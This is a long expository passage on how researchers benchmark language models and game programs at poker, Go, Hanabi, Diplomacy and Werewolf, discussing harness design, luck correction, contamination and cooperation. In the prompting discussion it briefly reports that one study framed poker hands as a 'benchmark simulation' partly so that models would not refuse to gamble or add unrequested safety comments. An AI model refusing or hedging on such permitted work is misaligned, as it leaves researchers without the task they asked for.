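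Testers connect a model to the game through a harness, a program that presents the position, prompts the model for a move in a fixed format and passes the move to the game. In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, the harness gives the model its cards, the stacks, the betting so far and a list of legal actions. The model returns an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. In Go, the harness can present the position as a list of moves, a grid of numbers or a picture.

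A language model can write anything, including an illegal move, whereas a specialised program chooses only from the legal ones. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kaggle Game Arena, a platform on which models play each other, handles this. In its poker test, a model that names an illegal action gets one more try. A second mistake counts as a check, or as a fold if there is a bet to call, so a formatting error can lose as many chips as a bad decision. The platform's chess test does not list the legal moves, and the weakest models often needed more than ten retries in a game. Few of these retries came early in the game, probably in part because the models had memorised standard openings.

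The instructions also affect how a model plays. Kaggle's poker prompt, which professionals helped to write, tells models to maximise their average winnings and to depart from equilibrium play only to exploit an opponent. Without these instructions, a model might reasonably protect its chips or try to be entertaining. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each six-player hand to the models as a "benchmark simulation", partly to stop them from refusing to gamble or adding comments about safety.

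Another problem is contamination, meaning that the answers may already be in a model's training data. A model can't memorise a poker match, because the cards are random, but charts of good opening play are easy to find. Classical Go problems and their solutions have been in print for centuries. A tester can rotate a Go problem or swap the colours, which makes the solution harder to recall without changing it. Published advice has evidently not been enough in poker, since the best models of March 2026 still chose actions with the wrong frequencies in the first betting round, which the charts cover best.

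### Results against GTO Wizard AI in March 2026

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 separate hands against GTO Wizard AI, without a calculator or any other tool. The table shows some of the results. The second column uses AIVAT to correct for luck, and the last shows the chips actually won or lost.

| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard deviation | Actual result (bb/100) |
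|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | 3.9 | −22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 | −12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | 6.9 | −54.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
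| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | 15.3 | −190.2 |

These standard deviations come from the study's detailed results. Many of the ± figures in its summary, including those for the four simple players, are about twice as large and appear to be 95% margins.

The top five results are too close to rank, since the gap between first and fifth is about one standard deviation of the difference. The improvement over time is much clearer. GPT-4 lost more than it would have by folding every hand, while GPT-5.3, released two years and nine months later, lost about a quarter as much as a player who always folds.

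The last column shows that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead of a superhuman program after 5,000 hands. A match this short needs a correction for luck. Without AIVAT, a tester might have wrongly concluded that language models had overtaken specialised poker programs.

Reasoning before each action made a large difference. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 when it answered directly and 17.8 bb/100 when it reasoned at length. The run with lengthy reasoning cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time. But more reasoning does not always help. GPT-5.3 did about equally well at its two highest reasoning settings, although the top one cost 3.6 times as much.

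GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 is hard to compare with human play because no professionals took part in the study. The four specialists who faced Libratus lost 14.7 bb/100, and Dong Kim lost 16.5 bb/100 to ReBeL. GPT-5.3 lost by about the same margin, but to a different program, GTO Wizard AI. Concluding that GPT-5.3 had reached professional level would be risky, because a professional would look for weaknesses in its play that GTO Wizard AI does not try to exploit.

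### Misread cards and predictable play

Even GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, which are worth more because they make flushes more often. It mostly made this mistake before the flop and then carried it through the rest of the hand.

The notation may partly cause this mistake. Players write a suited queen and nine as "Q9s", while the harness wrote the queen of diamonds and nine of spades as "Qd9s". In all five examples that Provost and colleagues print, the second card is a spade, so the text ends in the same letter as a suited hand. If so, writing out the names of the suits might remove many of the errors without making the model any better at poker. Older models made stranger mistakes, such as when GPT-4 reported five of a kind on a board with three fives.

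The models also randomised too little. Facing a raise before the flop, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else, so an observant opponent would know that a re-raise meant a very strong hand. The models' explanations suggest this is because they look for the best action with the cards they hold, without considering what they would do with the other hands they might have.

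GTO Wizard AI barely punishes a player for never bluffing, because it plays a fixed strategy close to equilibrium. Suppose the pot on the river is $100, a player can bet $100, and 6 of the player's 24 possible hands are certain to win. An equilibrium opponent calls half the time, so each winning hand earns an average of $150 and each bluff earns nothing. The player makes $900 over the 24 hands with or without bluffs. An opponent who notices that the player never bluffs will fold every time, so the six winning hands will earn only $600.

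Being predictable therefore barely lowers a model's score against GTO Wizard AI. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable and want to add an opponent that adapts. The models are also prompted to win as much as possible from a program that approximates equilibrium, so their lack of mixing doesn't show whether they would mix properly if they had a reason to.

### Models against each other

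Google DeepMind and Kaggle added heads-up hold'em to Game Arena in February 2026. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) announced a three-day broadcast in which the top eight models played a knockout tournament. The published ranking is based on a much larger set of games, in which each of ten models played 20,000 hands against every other model.

The models played matches of 100 hands, each match twice with the cards swapped. Stacks were 100 big blinds, half as deep as in the GTO Wizard Benchmark. During a match, a model could read the full record of earlier hands, including the opponent's private cards. Kaggle's test therefore rewards adapting to an opponent, while every hand in the GTO Wizard Benchmark starts afresh.

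GPT-5.2 came first with +46.6 bb/100, followed by o3 with +29.7 and Grok 4 with +27.1. GPT-5 mini came last with −94.9. Three models also played in the March study, and the order changed:

| Model | Against other models, February 2026 (bb/100) | Against GTO Wizard AI, March 2026 (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

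Grok 4 played very aggressively. When an opponent opened with a raise, it re-raised 57% of the time, far more often than any other model. This won a lot from weak players, and Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. But it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. GTO Wizard AI does not fold too often when someone re-raises, so the same style probably hurt Grok 4 against it. The stacks were also deeper, so mistakes in large pots would have lost more chips.

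The ten results add up to zero, so GPT-5 mini's losses added an average of about 10.5 bb/100 to the other nine models' results. That is more than Gemini 3 Flash's profit of 5.5 and most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 12.8. If a stronger model had played in place of GPT-5 mini, some of the profitable models could have lost.

Rankings also depend on whether the tester counts chips or matches. GPT-5 mini lost the most chips by far, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro opened with a raise only 53% of the time and folded 44% of its big blinds when the opponent raised. A player this cautious can steadily lose small amounts to a reckless opponent, who wins many matches narrowly but loses a few badly.

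### Newer models in November 2026

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results from the same platform, with poker data up to 8 October. Each 100-hand match counts as a win, loss or draw, and these results determine the models' Elo ratings, with the weakest of 28 models at zero.

| Place | Model | Elo rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | 439 | 418 to 458 |
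| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 | 403 to 433 |
| 3 | GPT-5.5 | 412 | 396 to 431 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 | 367 to 392 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 363 | 351 to 375 |
| 12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 352 | 340 to 364 |
| 19 | GPT-5.4 | 312 | 300 to 326 |
| 27 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 187 | 157 to 213 |
| 28 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | −76 to 66 |

The top three are close together, but GPT-6 Astra is clearly stronger than GPT-5.4. With a lead of 127 points, it should win about two thirds of their matches. The ratings cover a much narrower range than the chess ratings in the same study, where 1,648 points separate first from last. Much of this difference comes from luck, because the weaker player often wins over 100 hands.

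These ratings cannot show how much GPT-6 Astra would lose to GTO Wizard AI. GPT-5.4 is a poor basis for comparing the two tests, because it was near the top in March with its highest reasoning setting but is only 19th here. If the platform used each company's default settings, as it did in February, GPT-5.4 may have reasoned much less here than in the March study, where its reasoning and non-reasoning versions differed by 40 bb/100.

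Gemini 3.5 Flash's last place is also suspicious, because its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, is 358 points ahead. Trouble with the answer format could explain such a large gap between neighbouring versions, but the ratings alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Eleven of the 39 models on the platform have no poker rating. They include Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads the overall ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra does not appear in the study.

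### Other ways to test poker

Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025) seated ten models, rather than two, at one table. By December 2025, 17 models had played 20,000 hands in games of 100. Chips carried over from hand to hand, and a model that lost all its chips was out. GPT-5.2 came first as well, but Gemini 3 Flash came third with a cautious style that earned little at Kaggle's two-player table.

The blinds help explain this. A player who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100 heads-up but only 15 at a ten-seat table, where each player posts the blinds once every ten hands. Players there can therefore benefit from waiting for good cards, particularly when any of nine opponents may hold a strong hand. The rating also depends on chip counts and the order of elimination, so players gain from surviving, which they don't when stacks reset after every hand. Luck remains a serious problem. When Vals AI repeated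 games with the same seating but different cards, the same model's final chip count varied widely.

*Poker Arena* (2026) replaces the single ranking with a profile of nine measures. It covers seven models in 50 tournaments, and four of the models lead on at least one measure. Lasting memory helped GPT, hurt Kimi and made no difference to Claude. A profile can show that a model reads opponents well but bets badly, which a win rate would hide. But the tournaments contained only 1,000 hands. In a heads-up match of that length, luck alone would move a win rate by about 50 bb/100, assuming the standard deviation of 16 big blinds per hand estimated for GTO Wizard AI's match with Slumbot. Small differences in any measure that depends on winnings therefore mean little.

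PokerBench avoids the luck of the deal by asking 11,000 fixed questions with known solutions. It is inexpensive to run, repeatable, and can show exactly which decisions a model gets wrong. But it is also the poker test most open to contamination, because the questions never change. A single answer also can't show whether a model would mix two good actions in the right proportions.

In Husky Hold'em, language models write programs that play poker. A program can generate random numbers and will not confuse suits partway through a hand, so this design removes the two weaknesses that stand out in the GTO Wizard study. It tests whether a model can turn knowledge of poker into working code, which a model could do well even if it plays badly itself.

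### LoGos and professional-level Go

General language models have been much weaker at Go than at poker. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several on 1,000 positions and counted a move as correct if it was among KataGo's candidate moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.3%, o1-mini 27.3% and DeepSeek-R1 17.6%. A network that imitates human beginners scored 67.4%.

They then trained their own model, LoGos, in two stages. In the first, an existing language model learned from 10 million Go positions that KataGo had analysed, mixed with long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The Go examples followed a template that gave the player to move, several possible moves with likely continuations, and a final choice. In the second stage, the model reasoned about positions in its own words. Its reward was higher when KataGo ranked its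 move higher and when its estimate of the chance of winning was more accurate.

LoGos reached 88.6%, compared with 87.8% for a network that imitates top amateurs and professionals. It also kept its general abilities, scoring 96.5% on a standard mathematics test. Both training stages were necessary. Models that skipped the first stage never reached beginner level, and models that learned only the final move in that stage, without the template, stayed below 50%.

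Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays at a professional level, but their measure favours it. LoGos was trained on KataGo's candidate moves and then scored against them, while the imitation networks learned to copy human moves. A lead of 0.8 percentage points across 1,000 positions could also be due to chance. And a player who errs on one move in nine may err on the move that decides the game, which an average over separate positions doesn't show.

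The format of the position mattered here too. LoGos became less accurate as the list of moves grew longer, because it had to work out the board position from the list. Adding a 19-by-19 grid of the current board largely solved this, even after 200 moves.

Good moves often came with ambiguous or wrong explanations. Strong amateurs checked 226 answers and approved the moves in 218 of them. They judged 121 of the explanations for those 218 moves correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong.

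Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, looked for the cause in a basic tactical idea, atari. A move gives atari when it leaves an opposing group with a single liberty, so that the next move can capture it. They made 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in where one stone was placed, which determined whether a given move gave atari. A version of the smaller LoGos model with extra training on Go terms got both positions right in 14.6% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In 58.1% of pairs, it classified the move as atari in both positions.

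The mistake was associated with poor move choices. When the model wrongly labelled a move as atari and clearly rated it as winning or losing compared with the alternative, it preferred the move 91% of the time, although KataGo considered it much worse. Chen and colleagues tested only this retrained model, and their extra training may have caused some of the errors. Still, the result suggests a model can learn which shapes usually go with a good move without reliably counting the liberties that make the move work.

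### TsuGO and life-and-death problems

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in August 2026 on 600 problems in which the player has to save or capture a group. In one version the model chose from four first moves, and in the other it could play anywhere. The table shows the percentage of correct first moves.

| Player | Choice of move | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
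| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Four options | 80 | 40 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Open | 65 | 21 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Four options | 52 | 28 | 34 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 28 | 11 | 4 |
| KataGo, 200 visits | Four options | 97 | 75 | 58 |
| KataGo, 200 visits | Open | 49 | 46 | 43 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80% on the easier problems with options and 19% on the harder ones without them. Harder problems lowered its score by 46 or 47 points whether or not it had the options, while removing the options lowered it by about 15. Kimi depended more on the options and almost never solved a hard problem without them.

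Four options also allow guessing, which is right 25% of the time. If Gemini could solve 19% of the hard problems unaided and guessed on the rest, it would score 39%. It scored only 33%, so it seems to have done worse than chance on the rest by picking wrong options that the designers had chosen to be tempting.

Bai and colleagues also reconstructed which moves each model considered while reasoning. Better models found the right move earlier and spent more effort on it, while weaker ones jumped between shallow lines of play. They conclude that organising the search is a major bottleneck, though failed attempts also included misplaced coordinates, forgotten stones and misread pictures. The analysis is less certain for Gemini, because its maker reveals only summaries of its reasoning.

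KataGo's own drop from 97% to 49% on easy problems suggests a limit in the test. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the stored solution, but KataGo picks moves to win the whole game and may play elsewhere on the board. LoGos also kept playing away from the problem, so the researchers could not use its reasoning in their analysis.

These Go results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models play. The newest general models in the three studies are Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, o1-mini from OpenAI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Kaggle's ten games do not include Go, so GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon have no Go rating there either.

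### Does the score belong to the model?

Most of these tests give the model only the position and a prompt, but other researchers study how well a model can play with help. ToolPoker lets a language model call a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play for a particular situation. With PokerSkill, Li and colleagues report expert-level play without a solver or further training of the model.

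Solvers and written guidance address different weaknesses. A solver can supply the correct frequencies, which the models in the March study lacked. But the model still has to describe the situation correctly. If it enters an offsuit queen and nine as suited, the solver returns a good strategy for the wrong hand. Written guidance can prompt a model to check its suits or consider its whole range, but the model must still do the calculations itself.

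When a solver chooses the action, it would be misleading to credit the model with the poker skill. The model only calls the solver when needed, describes the hand and uses the answer. Written instructions are a less clear case, because human players also learn from books and still get credit for their results. But detailed instructions can amount to a strategy that someone else worked out, with the model only looking up the right action.

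A tester can separate the language model's contribution from the solver's by changing one part at a time. If a weak model with the solver plays as well as a strong one, the solver explains most of the result. If the same instructions help one model far more than another, the better model is adding something. The tester should also run the solver without a language model, using an ordinary program to enter the cards, because a model that only passes messages can make the result worse.

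A language model's own skill is hard to isolate even when it plays without outside help. LoGos plays without KataGo, but it learned from KataGo's judgments. GPT-5.4's poker result changed by 40 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) with its reasoning setting. A poker or Go score therefore applies to a particular setup, and a fair comparison gives both models the same prompt and tools and a similar reasoning budget.

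## Adding players or shared interests

A program can become superhuman at Go or heads-up hold'em without making a deal. Both are two-player zero-sum games, so the players have nothing to bargain over, no reason to make or believe promises, and no third player to ally with. They also don't have to agree on which equilibrium to play, because any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the same minimum expected result.

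In many situations outside games, people's interests partly agree and partly conflict. Game theorists call these mixed-motive situations. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver in heavy traffic who wants to cross several lanes. Another driver is willing to make room, but only if the first car will move on instead of staying in the lane. Both can benefit if one makes a promise that the other trusts. A program's win at Go is almost no evidence of how well it would handle this situation.

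### Why the equilibrium guarantee fails with three players

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player using an equilibrium strategy can only benefit if the opponent departs from a best response to it. With three players, one opponent's departure can hurt the player using the equilibrium strategy and help the other opponent.

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players may still gain by changing together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails at the same time. If all three match, no chips change hands. Otherwise the odd one out pays one chip to each of the others. If everyone chooses at random, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But two players could agree in advance to always show the same side, choosing it by a secret random sequence. The third player would then be the odd one out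 half the time and lose an average of one chip per round, whatever they do.

The guarantee can fail even when nobody colludes. *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, which can happen in infinitely many ways.

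If the ring is marked like a clock face, the equilibria for three players include 12, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and 2, 6 and 10. If each player works out a different one of these, they might choose 12, 5 and 10. The players at 10 and 12 are then only two hours apart instead of four, although each chose a position from an equilibrium. The player at 12 could have been three and a half hours from the nearest rival by choosing half past one. Facebook used the same game in its announcement of the poker program Pluribus to explain how a player can lose with an exact equilibrium strategy.

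Equilibria are also harder to find. No known algorithm finds one efficiently in general once a game has three players, even if it is zero-sum. Brown and Sandholm explain that the zero-sum condition no longer helps because any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player, who makes no decisions and offsets the other two players' combined gains or losses. Solving three-player zero-sum games is therefore at least as hard as solving any two-player game.

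### Pluribus in six-player hold'em

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to beat strong human players at six-player no-limit hold'em, without requiring it to reach an equilibrium. Pluribus first computed a blueprint strategy through self-play, using a form of CFR that samples hands. This took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

Pluribus mostly follows this blueprint strategy in the first betting round and searches for a better one after that. Libratus could search to the end of a hand, but with six players this takes too long, so Pluribus stops earlier. At each stopping point, the search lets every player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. This discourages one-sided play, because the other players can switch to a strategy that exploits it.

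Pluribus played two kinds of match against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The results are in big blinds per hundred hands and are adjusted with AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck.

| Format | Professionals | Hands | Pluribus's result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus and five humans | 13, playing five at a time | 10,000 | +4.8 | 2.5 |
| Five copies of Pluribus and one human | 2, playing separately | 10,000 | +3.2 | 1.5 |

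Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was profitable. If it had no edge, it would have had a 2.8% chance of doing this well in the first format and a 1.4% chance in the second. The size of the edge is much less certain, since the 95% range for the first format is about −0.1 to 9.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The results also can't be used to rank Pluribus against any one of the 13 professionals, because luck had too much influence on their individual results, and one of them may have been winning more from the table than Pluribus was.

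Pluribus succeeded without a theoretical guarantee that it would. With more than two players, CFR still pushes each player's average regret towards zero, but the opponents in training are versions of the program itself, so low regret there does not guarantee good results against people.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that self-play may have been enough in multiplayer poker because the game gives players few opportunities to cooperate. Players also fold often, which soon reduces many hands to two people and makes them more like heads-up poker.

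Poker's rules against collusion help keep cooperation between players rare. Two partners who could share information about their cards, or raise each other to drive out a third player, would have an advantage that Pluribus never trained against. The match conditions also discouraged teamwork. Brown and Sandholm gave the professionals aliases, did not tell them who else was taking part, and paid them according to their own results. In the second format, the copies of Pluribus had no information identifying their opponents, so they could not deliberately team up against the human. The results are good evidence that Pluribus can beat people who play for themselves, but they don't show how it would perform against an alliance.

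### When two conventions are equally good

Shared interests create a different problem. Suppose two players each choose red or blue without talking. They each get a point if they match and nothing if they don't. Both choosing red is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing blue.

A program that trains through self-play will settle on one colour, say red, and then score a perfect 1 with a copy of itself. A second training run may just as easily settle on blue. If a tester pairs programs from separate runs, half the pairs will always match and half never will, for an average of 0.5. More self-play can't solve this, because every program already has a perfect score in training.

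*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a coordination game with ten levers. Two strangers earn 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine identical levers, or 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine because it gives the higher score. But two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random match only one time in nine, and average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever, which each can identify without agreeing in advance.

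Their method, other-play, finds this solution by training a program with a copy of itself that sees the game's interchangeable parts with shuffled labels. An agreement such as "always pull the third lever" no longer works, because the partner's third lever may be a different one. Both can still identify the 0.9 lever after any shuffle.

#### Hanabi with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five people in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, each numbered 1 to 5 in order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend one of a limited supply of hint tokens to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or number. There are too few hints to describe every card, so good teams give them extra meanings. For instance, a hint that a card is red may also mean that it is safe to play.

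In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues trained programs that scored at least 20 points when playing with copies of themselves. Scores fell sharply when they paired programs from separate training runs, and some programs scored almost nothing with any of the others. One program had learned to use colour hints to mean that its partner could discard their fourth card, while another used them to show which card to play.

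Hu and colleagues measured how much other-play helps. They treated the five colours as interchangeable and also tried an extra training task in which the program predicts whether each card is playable.

| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
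| Other-play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods look almost the same in the first column, so a tester who only paired each program with itself would have missed the difference.

They then recruited 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with each of two programs. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play program and 9.15 with a leading self-play program. The self-play program had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Doing well with separately trained programs therefore does not guarantee doing well with people. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes pairing separately trained programs as an easy substitute for tests with humans or entirely different programs.

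Tests with people are slow, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides artificial partners that imitate human play and are based on more than 100,000 human games. These partners make the test repeatable, though a program could still adapt to their particular habits.

#### Language models and the cat-and-dog game

Language models might coordinate better, since they are trained on so much writing about human conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. They share a score, gaining 10 points for a right guess and losing 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal.

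Signalling with the light earns 10 points if the players have agreed on a code. Otherwise "on" is as likely to mean cat as dog, so signalling averages zero, while removing the wall guarantees 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro described the choice of code as arbitrary but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2 read "on" as dog and called this the natural convention.

Stronger models were not reliably better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

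A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the models to take the guaranteed 5 points. So the models could play the safe strategy but often didn't see that they needed it. The same instruction made them too cautious in games where partners could have developed a convention as they played.

### Cicero and negotiation

After Pluribus, Brown told Scientific American, in *Humans Fold*, that the six-player game had been the final milestone in poker and that the next step was to go beyond poker. One result was Cicero, which Brown, Bakhtin and their colleagues at Meta built to play Diplomacy.

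In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territories called supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so allies can do things neither could alone. But no promise is binding, and only one player can win outright.

Self-play from scratch had produced a superhuman program for a two-player version, but the same approach did badly with several human players, even when nobody could send messages. The program had learned to expect behaviour that human allies did not follow. Cicero therefore starts from a model of how people play, which its designers trained on games from the website webDiplomacy. To predict what a player will do, it looks for a strategy that maximises

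expected result − λ × distance from human play

When λ is large, Cicero predicts that the player will act like a typical human in that position, given the conversation so far. When λ is small, it predicts that the player will choose whatever works best. Cicero also used this balance in its self-play training, so that it could improve on human tactics without drifting too far from human habits.

A separate language model, trained on about 13 million messages between human players, writes the messages. Each training message was labelled with the moves it seemed to be about. During a game, the planning part of Cicero supplies the moves it intends to make and those it is seeking from the other player, and the language model bases its message on them. Filters then remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy. Cicero was largely honest as a result, although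 it could change its plans after making a promise.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league, where its opponents did not know they were facing a program. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game. This shows that a program can do well among people in a game where it needs allies. However, the league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn, which left little time for complicated deals and may have helped hide Cicero's mistakes.

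The score also doesn't show how much of the success came from negotiating. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication added only 0.2 supply centres (95% range −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

Messages between copies of Cicero may matter less than messages to people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran about two dozen games with humans. Cicero won nearly all of them, but it was less persuasive and less deceptive than the human players. When asked to look out for a program, the players could reliably identify it. Cicero was an excellent Diplomacy player mainly because of its tactics, so its wins are weaker evidence of negotiating skill than they first appear.

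### Language models in Diplomacy and Werewolf

Early language models struggled with the basic rules of Diplomacy. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1, o1-preview and GPT-4o could finish a minimal single-player version. A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had models play complete games with negotiation. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally scored higher, and o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even while building a large army.

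Using the same six opponents makes the scores easy to compare, but a model could do well just by learning to handle one fairly weak negotiator. The models also made errors in 6–14% of their orders, so a low score could reflect trouble with the format as well as poor diplomacy.

Kaggle added the party game Werewolf to Game Arena at the same time as poker. Villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them using only conversation and votes. Models play both roles, so the game tests both lying and detecting lies. Kelly reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking of 22 January 2026, and that they detected when a player's votes did not match the player's statements. Google makes both models and owns Kaggle, so a similar result from an outside tester would be useful.

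Unlike heads-up poker, Werewolf tests trust, because a villager needs help from players who may be lying. But it involves little bargaining, because the two teams have opposite goals and no deal between a villager and a werewolf would benefit both sides. A model's result also depends on its teammates, who can vote out the wrong player however well the model argues.

### Has the field spent too much effort on zero-sum games?

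Dafoe and colleagues point out that if two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority involve some common interest. Adding a third player usually creates another opportunity to cooperate, even if only against one of the others. Yet many of the best-known achievements in multi-agent AI are in games of pure conflict.

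They also counted citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent research went to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They identified the topics by keywords such as "chess", so these figures are rough. The count of 144 games is also limited evidence, because it treats every game as equally important and doesn't measure how often each occurs in real life. Still, the results with Hanabi and Diplomacy support their main concern that programs trained only against themselves can fail when they need people's cooperation.

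Zero-sum games allow much more exact measurement. Researchers can define exploitability without choosing a particular opponent, and in small games they can calculate it. Hanabi has no equivalent measure, since the same program can score 24 with one partner and 2 with another. Adversarial settings such as cybersecurity also matter in their own right.

Methods from zero-sum games have also been useful in other games. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that CFR has improved programs in mixed-motive settings. Cicero's training loop uses planning within self-play, much like those of AlphaZero and ReBeL. But its designers had to add human data to make the loop work with human allies, just as Hu and colleagues had to change self-play for Hanabi. Go and poker have therefore produced useful algorithms, but testers need other games to learn whether programs built with them cooperate well.

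### Choosing a game to support a claim

A tester should start with the claimed ability and choose a game in which a program without it would do badly. Choosing what to compare the program against matters as much as choosing the game.

| Claim about the program | Suitable game | Comparison that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A single opponent cannot easily beat it | Go or heads-up hold'em | Results against an attacker trained to exploit it |
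| It does well among several self-interested players | Six-player hold'em | Results with different groups of opponents, and with collusion if the claim includes it |
| It can work with strangers | Hanabi or the cat-and-dog game | Scores with its own copy, with unfamiliar programs and with people |
| It negotiates well | Diplomacy | The same program with and without messages |
| It can detect lies | Werewolf | Results as a villager, with many combinations of teammates |

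In cooperative games, the tester also has to decide how much information to give the program about its partners. For Hanabi, Bard and colleagues recommend showing it ten games that its future teammates play among themselves, then testing it in a single game and erasing its memory before the next trial. This measures how quickly it learns an existing convention. In the cat-and-dog game, the program sees no example games, so the test measures whether it can detect that no convention exists yet.

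## Judging what a win shows about general competence

KataGo beats professionals but loses to an adversarial program that amateurs can beat, so whether it is superhuman at Go depends on its opponents. A win can support at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The program beats these opponents | Enough games, under stated conditions |
| It has no cheaply found weakness | Serious attempts to train an attacker against it, all of which failed |
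| Its method works in other games | Programs built the same way and trained on those games |
| The trained program adapts to new tasks | Results on tasks new to both the program and its developers, with a record of how much practice it needed |
| It is competent outside games | Results on other work; to credit the game, a comparison with the same system before it learned to play |

A program can meet a later condition in this table without meeting an earlier one. For example, the language models of March 2026 could write software and solve mathematics problems, but they lost to GTO Wizard AI at hold'em.

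A method that works in many games is especially easy to confuse with a single trained program that plays many games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, illustrates the difference with DreamerV3, a learning program whose designers used one training configuration for more than 150 tasks. They still trained a separate network for each task, so what a network learned on one task didn't help with the next. Gato, another program in the survey, used a single network for Atari games, robotics and language, but it had trained on all three, so its results don't show how it would do with an unfamiliar game.

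### The case for generality

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) contains the most ambitious argument from Go to general intelligence. David Silver led the research on AlphaGo. The paper's hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the single purpose of maximising reward.

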